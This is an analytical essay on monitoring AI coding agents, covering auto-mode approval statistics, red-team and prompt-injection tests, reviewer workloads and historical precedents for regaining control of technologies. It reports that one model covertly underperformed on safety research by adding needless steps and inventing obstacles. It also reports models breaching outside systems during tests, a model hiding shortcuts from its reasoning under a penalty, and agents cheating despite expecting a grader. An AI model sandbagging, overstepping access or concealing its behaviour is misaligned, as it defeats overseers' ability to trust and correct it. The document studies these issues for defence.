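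The experiment was staged, and a wrong approval had no consequences for the testers. People might look harder at a command that could erase their own work, but the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic sells the product it was testing and benefits when customers let agents run for longer. It does not report how many different commands the study used, so the 89% might depend on a fairly small set. It also does not report a false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands.

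Still, people working on real projects would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that auto mode let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

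### Adding a person behind the automated check

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would therefore have blocked only 6 more commands than auto mode alone. A firm could catch nearly everything by using both if people and software missed different things, but in this test the people added little.

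| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have caught 943 commands and missed 110. That is a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone and 13.6% for the testers alone.

If the testers' misses were unrelated to auto mode's, the testers should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, or about 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% is below 13.6%. AI models are known to share blind spots with each other, and the testers apparently shared some with auto mode, perhaps because the commands it allowed looked like ordinary work.

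Catching these extra commands would also take a lot of human time. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a person has to approve everything that auto mode allows. At the rates in the experiment, that person would answer about 1.8 million prompts for each additional dangerous command caught. At five seconds a prompt, this would take about 2,400 hours, more than a working year.

This is a good argument against having a person click through every action after the software has checked it, but not against human review in general. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Someone who examines three such changes a day and knows what their company is trying to do has a very different job from a tester who has already answered fifty prompts, and the experiment does not measure how well such a reviewer would do.

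People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous, but they have at least considered it. This suggests that people should review plans and major changes, while software checks individual commands.

### What happens in ordinary use

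Many users had already stopped checking commands by the time auto mode became the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. For these users, auto mode often adds a check where there was none, rather than replacing a tired person's review. Gusto, the payroll company, adopted auto mode partly because prompts were making engineers more likely to bypass checks.

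Defaults matter because people who dislike prompts are unlikely to look for a better safeguard. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12. Non-interactive runs still start in manual mode.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. All the sessions had been flagged for review by its safety software and came from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and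 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The two modes could still be equally dangerous overall, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious unrequested harm, and the safety software flags all the harmful sessions along with some harmless ones that look suspicious. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs include more odd-looking actions, only 2.4% do.

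The bias could also make the benefit look smaller than it is. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The AI model that graded the sessions may have overlooked the same harms as the classifier. The field data point in the same direction as the experiment, but they are much weaker evidence.

Better checking could also encourage firms to give agents more work. In the experiment, 910 dangerous commands got past people and 116 got past auto mode. A firm that switched from prompts to auto mode could therefore face nearly eight times as many dangerous commands and still let through no more than before. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). That increase is much smaller than eightfold, so for a firm that had relied on prompts, the better checking probably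 outweighs the extra work. A firm whose staff had been reviewing commands carefully would gain less.

### Tests against deliberate attacks

An agent can also cause harm because somebody tricks it. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again on attacks new to Anthropic. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A firm that updates its monitor therefore needs to test it on old cases as well as new ones.

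Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. But the result shows that determined attackers could still get some harmful actions through.

Another test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each against several models. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own automated check called Auto-review.

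| Models | Successful attacks without the check | Successful attacks with the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode's perfect score is weak evidence about monitoring, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% success rate without auto mode is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had very few attacks to stop. The OpenAI result is more informative. OpenAI's check cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of the check shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figure may already be out of date.

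The designers also fixed the scenarios in advance and tuned them against an older Claude model. Someone preparing an attack on a current model might do better. This is one reason Willison still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### Cursor's Auto-review

The code editor Cursor has a similar feature, also called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that fixed rules and sandboxes, which confine an agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, handle most actions. A small AI model judges the rest against what the user asked for, and is stricter when more is at stake. It can open files before deciding, because the safety of running a script depends on its contents. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation instead of prompting the user.

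Cursor's developers started with about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions, removed repeated actions and labelled 6,122 examples. Dangerous actions were too rare in these sessions to test the monitor properly, so the developers also made up cases, such as an agent reading secrets or touching production data. They ran each case several times. If the monitor allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually found their instructions were too vague.

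Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, so auto-review should be much less irritating. But Gomes and McPeak do not report how many harmful actions it catches, so its catch rate can't be compared with auto mode's 89%. If 20 out of 10,000 reviewed actions are harmful, a monitor that blocks 400 of the 10,000 (4%) could be stopping all 20 or none.

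Block rates are easy to publish because a company can count blocked actions automatically. To calculate a catch rate, someone must know which actions were harmful, including those the monitor allowed, so the best figures come from tests in which researchers inserted the dangerous actions themselves.

### Keeping reviewers within their limits

A firm can run the same kind of test on its own reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting artificial failures, known bad outputs, and replays of near misses among the requests that reviewers handle. Real past cases may have no known right answer, so the firm can give people plenty of time to examine them, then compare their findings with what reviewers catch at their normal workload.

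The firm can use the results to set a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. It should also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they overrule the agent or pass a case on. A reviewer who approves 200 requests an hour at a few seconds each is probably overloaded, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose a firm's automated monitor refers 60 actions an hour to one reviewer, and three of them are harmful. To test the reviewer, the firm plants 20 errors at this workload, and the reviewer catches 8 (40%). The firm then cuts the load to 20 actions an hour and plants another 20 errors, and the reviewer catches 18 (90%). The firm sets the limit at 20 actions an hour.

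The organization now has 40 more cases an hour than its one reviewer can check. It can hire two more reviewers, or it can sort the cases by risk, send the riskiest 20 to the existing reviewer and let automated rules decide the rest. The sorting will not be perfect, so we assume the riskiest 20 contain an average of 2.6 of the three harmful actions.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught per hour, out of 3 |
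| --- | --- |
| One reviewer handles all 60 cases | 1.2 |
| One reviewer handles the riskiest 20 | 2.3 |
| Three reviewers handle 20 cases each | 2.7 |

With the same staff, sorting catches almost twice as many harmful actions. But it also means that about 0.4 harmful actions an hour never reach a person, so the firm should let automated rules decide only on actions it can undo.

A single round of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who is excellent at spotting deleted databases may still miss a subtly biased hiring decision.

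The limit should leave reviewers time to stop agents and undo their work. It should also leave time for the decisions that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving for people so that they stay in practice.

### Harm that no single action reveals

Auto mode does best when a single action is plainly dangerous. In a long session at Anthropic, it stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A similar check might well have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Automated checks can do better than tired people at this kind of task, but they may not catch harm that builds up slowly, is spread over many actions, or is deliberately hidden.

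*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of a case where monitoring failed. OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra was doing safety research tasks badly. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

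The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the capabilities versions. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as dubious but avoided openly refusing them. Whatever the reason, the underperformance could slow safety research without involving any action that a classifier would have reason to block.

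People detected the problem by noticing a pattern and then comparing many tasks. If the marking criteria were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% would require about 500 criteria under each description. Judging a single action, however carefully, cannot replace that comparison. A firm looking for slow harm therefore needs to test agents' work over time as well as screen their actions.

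A monitor also misses anything it isn't given to read. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts selected by AI agents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the selection missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

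Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. People could not have searched nearly as many, since the company's safety reviewers read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week. The result is fairly reassuring about obvious break-ins but less so about subtler harm, because the search looked for internet access and one version of Claude was judging the work of other versions.

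### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It considered its safeguards likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm from unknown misalignment that affected a model's behaviour in general.

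METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

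The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions during the process.

If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is little evidence that the monitoring works. METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low will also weaken as models become more capable. To rely on monitoring instead, Anthropic would need to know how often it catches capable models that are trying to hide what they are doing, including when they spread harm over weeks of ordinary-looking work. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured whether a check could recognise one clearly dangerous command, which is much easier.

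## Whether the industrial and computing precedents apply to AI agents

Nobody appears to have applied *The Control Revolution* to AI agents at length. The plainest statement of a similar pattern is *We all built agents, nobody built HR*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. Its author's company, Redpanda, builds tools for governing agents. The article describes every major change in computing infrastructure as "capability first, governance after, panic in between". For example, companies split large programs into many small ones, then found they needed a service mesh, software that manages the traffic between them. Companies also moved their work to rented cloud computers, and a cloud security industry followed. The author thinks agents are now in the panic stage.

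According to a footnote, cloud security is still a work in progress. The two examples are therefore better evidence that people build control tools after a panic than that the tools restore control.

Other writers draw on management history. Shreves, in *Alfred Sloan Built the Modern Corporation. AI Is About to Dismantle It*, compares each agent to a division of General Motors and credits Sloan, who ran the company, with the lesson that the centre must get stronger as a firm decentralises. Telukunta and colleagues draw on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who proposed a channel that carries severe alarms past every layer of management to the person accountable. These ideas are useful for designing oversight, but they don't show how often control catches up with deployment. Three cases outside the railroads give a better idea of when it does.

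### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats began running on America's western rivers in 1811, and their boilers sometimes exploded. In 1838 the U.S. Congress provided for inspectors with no stake in making engines or boilers, but required them to inspect a boat only "when called upon". *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, a post on a mariners' forum, says the law focused on the criminal negligence of captains and operators and proved ineffective. Seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed another steamboat law in 1852, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

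Under the new act, a passenger steamer had to meet safety requirements, including regular hull and boiler inspections, to get its licence. Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* reports that the president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the system. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. The letter's writer had campaigned for the law, and seven months is a short period for judging its effect.

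*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and traffic, finds that the 1852 steamboat law sharply reduced explosions at first, unlike the 1838 law. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, perhaps partly because an explosion also destroyed the owner's boat. Federal research on boilers may have done more good than regulation. The 1852 law also did not end the danger, and in 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded, killing more than 1,000 people.

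Inspectors could also make things harder for the people they supervised. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) studies the failure of the Evans safety guard, a controversial device that the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 act.

The contrast between the two laws is relevant to AI companies because their outside reviewers mostly work by invitation, much like the inspectors of 1838. But regular inspection suits boilers better than agents, because a sound boiler will probably still be sound next month, while a supplier can update the model behind an agent overnight. Telukunta and colleagues cite the argument that occasional audits alone cannot control agents that decide for themselves how to carry out a task.

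### Software after 1968

In October 1968, about 50 specialists from 11 countries met in Garmisch, West Germany, for a NATO-sponsored conference on software engineering. Large programs were late, over budget and seriously flawed. Some participants described a widening gap between what people were trying to build and what they could build, and the problem became known as the software crisis. One participant, Kenneth Kolence, objected to the word "crisis" because routine programs such as payroll were working fine. Control over AI agents may vary by task in the same way, since a firm can have good control over an agent that sorts invoices but not over one that manages its databases.

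The early remedies were mostly better ways to write and test programs. Tools for tracking what complex software did while running came much later. In 2010 Google engineers described Dapper, which traced a user's request as it passed through many machines. Commercial observability products spread over the following decade.

Programmers repeatedly gained enough control to build larger systems, which then created new problems. Dapper, for example, dealt with websites running on thousands of machines, which did not exist in 1968. It would therefore be misleading to call this a single crisis that took 40 years to solve. Companies paid for much of the monitoring themselves because they lost money when their own services failed. They still have expensive outages, so the tools have made large systems manageable but not reliable.

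Some of those tools suit agents poorly. The first production version of Dapper recorded about one request in 1,024. That is enough to find out why a website is slow, because the same delay happens thousands of times. But if an agent deletes a database once, random sampling at that rate has about a 0.1% chance of recording it. The O'Reilly article therefore recommends keeping every input, output and tool call, and argues that storing them costs very little compared with running the model. Someone still has to find the important part of a complete record, which may also contain personal data that needs protection.

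### The flash crash and its audit trail

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* puts the brief loss at nearly $1 trillion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, had no complete record of orders across all the exchanges, and combining the separate records was slow and prone to error.

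The history in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) partly resembles Beniger's. Regulators long collected trading data on paper forms known as blue sheets, then replaced them with an electronic system in the late 1980s as trading grew. Legal settlements in 1996 and 2000 forced market organisations to build more detailed audit trails, but each covered only part of the market.

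The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail on May 26, 2010, 20 days after the flash crash. It had probably been working on the idea before the crash, which may have added urgency rather than created the demand. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body, which had to build the system, reported in July 2024 that it was fully implemented, 14 years after the crash.

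Simpler controls came much sooner. During the crash, a futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. In June 2010, regulators approved a trial of automatic pauses in individual shares whose prices moved too far. These circuit breakers did not need a complete record of who had traded what. The audit trail helps regulators reconstruct an event and look for market manipulation, but it does not stop a crash in progress.

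The trail has cost much more than the SEC expected, partly because trading grew so quickly.

| | 2016 plan | Later figure | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) | 10.5 times |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (2025 budget) | 4.4 times |
| Cost per million records | About $3.80 | About $1.60 | Down 58% |

The last row is approximate because it divides a 2025 budget by the number of records in 2024. It suggests that monitoring became cheaper per record, but not fast enough to keep the total cost down. The budget fell to about $156 million in 2026, after the SEC relaxed some requirements.

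There was a long dispute over how to fund the trail. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

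On November 20, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the audit trail and paying for it with money from Congress. The public has 60 days to comment after official publication, so the change is not yet law. Katten's *Letting The CAT In* (2026) explains that the SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges, which will probably pass them on to brokers and customers. The proposal would therefore change who runs the trail more than who ultimately pays for it.

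### Who closed the gap

Legislators and regulators played a large part in two of the cases, while buyers did most of the work in the third.

| Case | What failed | How long control took | Who paid | What forced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboats | Boilers exploded | 14 years from the first law to a more effective one | Owners, who had to meet safety requirements | Deaths, then Congress |
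| Software | Large programs were late and unreliable, and later hard to follow in use | Decades, with new problems along the way | Mostly companies that built or used software | Their own losses |
| Share trading | Prices collapsed, and records were too scattered to explain it quickly | Weeks for new circuit breakers, 14 years for the full trail | Exchanges and brokers, and probably investors | The crash, then the SEC |

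The difference fits Catalini and colleagues' argument that firms pay to prevent losses they bear themselves. A steamboat passenger could not judge the condition of a boiler, and an exchange has little reason to pay for records of activity on its competitors' markets. Agents can harm the firm that runs them or someone else. PocketOS had good reason to prevent another deletion of its own database, but OpenAI's agents broke into someone else's system. Firms may therefore buy much of the monitoring that protects them, but people outside the firm depend on the law for protection.

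The precedents also suggest that laws can be ineffective or slow. Explosions continued for 14 years after the 1838 act before Congress replaced it, and the trading rule took 12 years from adoption to full operation. By comparison, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A monitoring system designed for today's agents could be out of date long before it was finished, whereas a simple limit on what they may do could be ready much sooner.

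### The missing failures

These cases cannot show how often people regain control of a technology, because technologies that survive get more attention than those that people abandon. For example, hydrogen passenger airships largely disappeared after the *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937, so there is no account of that industry eventually learning to manage its fleets.

Suppose 100 technologies advance faster than people's ability to control them. People regain control of 40, abandon 40 and keep using 20 without proper control. A historian who studies only the 60 still in use will find that people regained control in two-thirds of cases, although the true figure is 40%. If the historian studies only industries with famous control systems, the figure will be 100%.

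There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because technologies that people controlled well from the start have no crisis to attract historians. We therefore can't infer from railroads, steamboats and stock markets how often deployment outpaces oversight.

Comparisons within a case are more useful than comparisons between cases. The two steamboat laws applied to the same technology but had different effects, and circuit breakers arrived years before the audit trail. Similar comparisons for agents would include companies that withdrew them as well as companies that kept them. A company that withdraws an agent has closed its control gap, but the withdrawal should not count as a success for monitoring.

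### How agents differ from trains

Dan Davies, in the newsletter Back of Mind, points out that a railroad company can look at a map and compare the cost of a bridge with the cost of going round a lake. With an information system, "the territory itself doesn't exist until you've built it", so the alternatives are harder to see. Early choices can also limit later ones. For example, a company that lets all its agents share one account may discover only after an accident that it cannot tell from its records which agent did what.

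#### Copying an agent takes almost no time

A railroad that wanted ten times as many trains had to train crews, buy locomotives, and perhaps lay more track. This gave managers some time to adapt. A company with enough computing power can copy an agent hundreds of times in an afternoon.

Suppose a company has ten people reviewing all the important decisions of 100 agents, and it increases the number of agents to 1,000. It now needs 100 reviewers, and until it hires more, it can review only a tenth of the important decisions. If it can hire and train one reviewer a week, it will take 90 weeks to catch up, provided it adds no more agents.

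Software monitors can be copied as easily as agents, so this difference matters most where people have to make the judgement. Copying also makes it harder to stop the right agent. If 13 agents share one access key, revoking it to stop one also stops the other 12. The O'Reilly article recommends giving every copy its own identity and permissions that expire with its task, so an operator can stop one without disrupting the rest. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that kill switches may still not work on agents in situations nobody anticipated.

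#### AI can monitor AI

An AI monitor may improve along with the agent it checks, since both can use a better model, whereas a faster locomotive did not improve the telegraph. This is a reason to expect oversight to keep up more easily with AI agents than it did on the railroads.

But the monitor can also share the agent's weaknesses. The O'Reilly article argues that a model used as a guard is also unpredictable and open to prompt injection. It recommends using fixed rules that run outside the agent's reach and keeping records that the agent cannot alter. Fixed rules work well for a clear limit, such as never writing to the company's accounts, but less well for keeping personal information inside the company, because someone has to decide what counts as personal information in an unfamiliar document.

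AI monitors can still be useful despite this objection, since auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Fixed rules can limit the damage when the monitor is wrong, and the monitor can handle cases the rules don't cover. The computing precedents are closer to AI monitoring than the railroad is, because programs have long monitored other programs. The pause that helped end the flash crash was automatic, but it followed a fixed rule and did not have to infer traders' intentions.

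#### An agent may respond to being watched

Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that, during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overstated the improvement.

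A model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without deciding to deceive anyone. Training makes penalised text less likely, and the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. The penalty alone does not distinguish between the two. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The policy keeps the reasoning more useful for monitoring, but developers need another way to discourage the bad behaviour.

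Agents may also respond to a monitor they only imagine. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* reports that during the Hugging Face incident, agents came to believe that a system they called "The Grader" would inspect their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They argued over whether it checked only the answer or also how they had reached it, but believing that somebody might check did not make them stop.

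People, unlike locomotives, have always been able to hide things from those who oversee them. Railroads collected reports partly to catch dishonest employees, and regulators use the audit trail to look for traders who place deceptive orders. Beniger's theory can therefore accommodate subjects that change their behavior when monitored. AI agents are new in that a developer can accidentally train this response into a model and then run thousands of copies of it.

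#### One error can repeat everywhere

When one steamboat's boiler exploded, the other boats usually kept running, but if many companies use the same AI model, an unusual input could make all their agents fail in the same way. Farrell and Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explain that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations. There may be no sign that the model is in such a situation.

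Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in any week. There will be an average of ten failures a week, whether or not they are related. If the failures are independent, more than 20 will occur in fewer than one week in 500, so a response team that can handle 20 will almost always cope. If they all have the same cause, nothing will happen in 99 weeks out of 100, and in the other week all 1,000 companies will need help at once. After a year without a failure, the companies may conclude that they are safe.

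Ordinary software already has this problem, and monitoring can cause it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software that monitors computers for attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand.

Errors can also spread when agents differ but react to one another. NDTV Profit's *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent* extends the example of automated trading and warns that thousands of agents could cause a crisis even if each does what its designers intended. A company that watches only its own agents might see nothing wrong. The audit trail is the best precedent here because it connects orders across the whole market, but a regulator had to make competitors share the data.

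Uniformity also has an advantage, because an AI company can protect all its customers by correcting one model, whereas a steamboat inspector had to visit every boiler. The company needs to test the correction and introduce it gradually, or it may spread a new error just as quickly.

### Who gains control

Beniger thought that control had returned in a more centralised form. Control also moved towards the centre in both government-led cases above. Local federal judges appointed the steamboat inspectors of 1838, but from 1852 inspectors worked under supervisors appointed by the president. The SEC now proposes to take over an audit trail that 29 market organisations own jointly.

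In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI will push firms in the same direction. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection to central planning, that much useful knowledge belongs to people on the spot and nobody can send it all to headquarters. A café manager, for example, may know what the neighbours like to eat but find it hard to write that knowledge down.

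Their model compares a firm in which headquarters owns two local businesses with one in which the managers own them. It uses two quantities:

- λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both businesses.
- α is the share of the value of that effort, without the coordination gain, that the manager could obtain alone.

The managers and headquarters divide what they earn according to what each contributes, so people put in more effort when they expect a larger share. The part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ ÷ 6 under central ownership and 1 ÷ 6 + α ÷ 2 under local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive when

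λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could obtain 20% of the value alone, central ownership would be certain to be better when coordination made the manager's effort more than 60% more valuable. It could also be better below that threshold, because it gives headquarters a stronger incentive too.

This result assumes that headquarters can use the managers' knowledge. If the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the model favours local ownership, as Hayek would expect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens the case for local ownership by turning local knowledge into data and helping headquarters process it. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but much of it concerns older information technology, so it is limited evidence about agents specifically.

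Monitoring could strengthen the effect. A complete record of an agent's work includes the instructions and corrections its users gave it. A company might install tracing to prevent accidents and later use the same records to learn what its branch managers know. It would then have less reason to let them make their own decisions.

In *Control*, Milton Mueller, a political economist who studies digital governance, objects to treating a whole society as something to control in this way. Mueller argues that an organisation is supposed to have a well-defined objective, but a society has no single one because its members want different things and disagree about who should decide. Mueller's main example is Cybersyn, Stafford Beer's attempt in the early 1970s to help run Chile's economy from a central computing hub. The project never collected the data it needed. Beer also proposed a dial in every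 home for people to show whether they were happy with the government, but it was unclear how their answers would change what the government did.

Better AI might solve Cybersyn's data problem, but it would not settle what goals the economy should serve. This objection is weaker against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, which is mainly about firms and measures success by what the parties produce together. But a firm's owner may want agents to work faster, while its staff want time to check them and its customers want their data kept safe. A monitor can show the owner that everything is under control when the customers would disagree.

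Farrell and Shalizi treat AI as one more social technology for processing information, alongside markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these work by reducing a complicated world to simpler summaries, much like the rationalization that Beniger described. A price, for example, leaves out most of what went into making a product. Large institutions could not function without such summaries, but the people who design the summaries have power over those whose circumstances are left out. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as another stage in an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago, and expect it to relieve some problems of organisation, worsen others and create new ones.

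This view suggests that more monitoring can give people a false sense of control. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) gives the example of central banks before the 2008 financial crisis. They reduced the economy to a few key variables, which looked stable, and paid little attention to the trouble building up in housing. A dashboard that counts the tasks agents finish and the commands blocked could hide slow damage in the same way. Farrell and Shalizi also think it is a mistake to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That is a useful caution against assuming that AI wants power, but a company still needs to control software that can delete its database, whether or not the software has motives.

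Control could also move to the companies that supply the agents. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) argues that a personal agent with access to someone's bank, calendar and email, and detailed knowledge of their preferences, is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Google and Microsoft already bundle agents with products people use every day. A supplier that also runs the monitoring would hold the records customers need to judge whether the agent is working in their interest.

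Von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, suggests rules requiring agents to work with rival services and serve their users' interests. Governments can also limit what a central monitor collects. The SEC's audit trail no longer collects customers' names and addresses, so regulators have to request them separately from brokers. This slows investigations, but whoever controls the trail cannot use it to look up everyone's trades by name.
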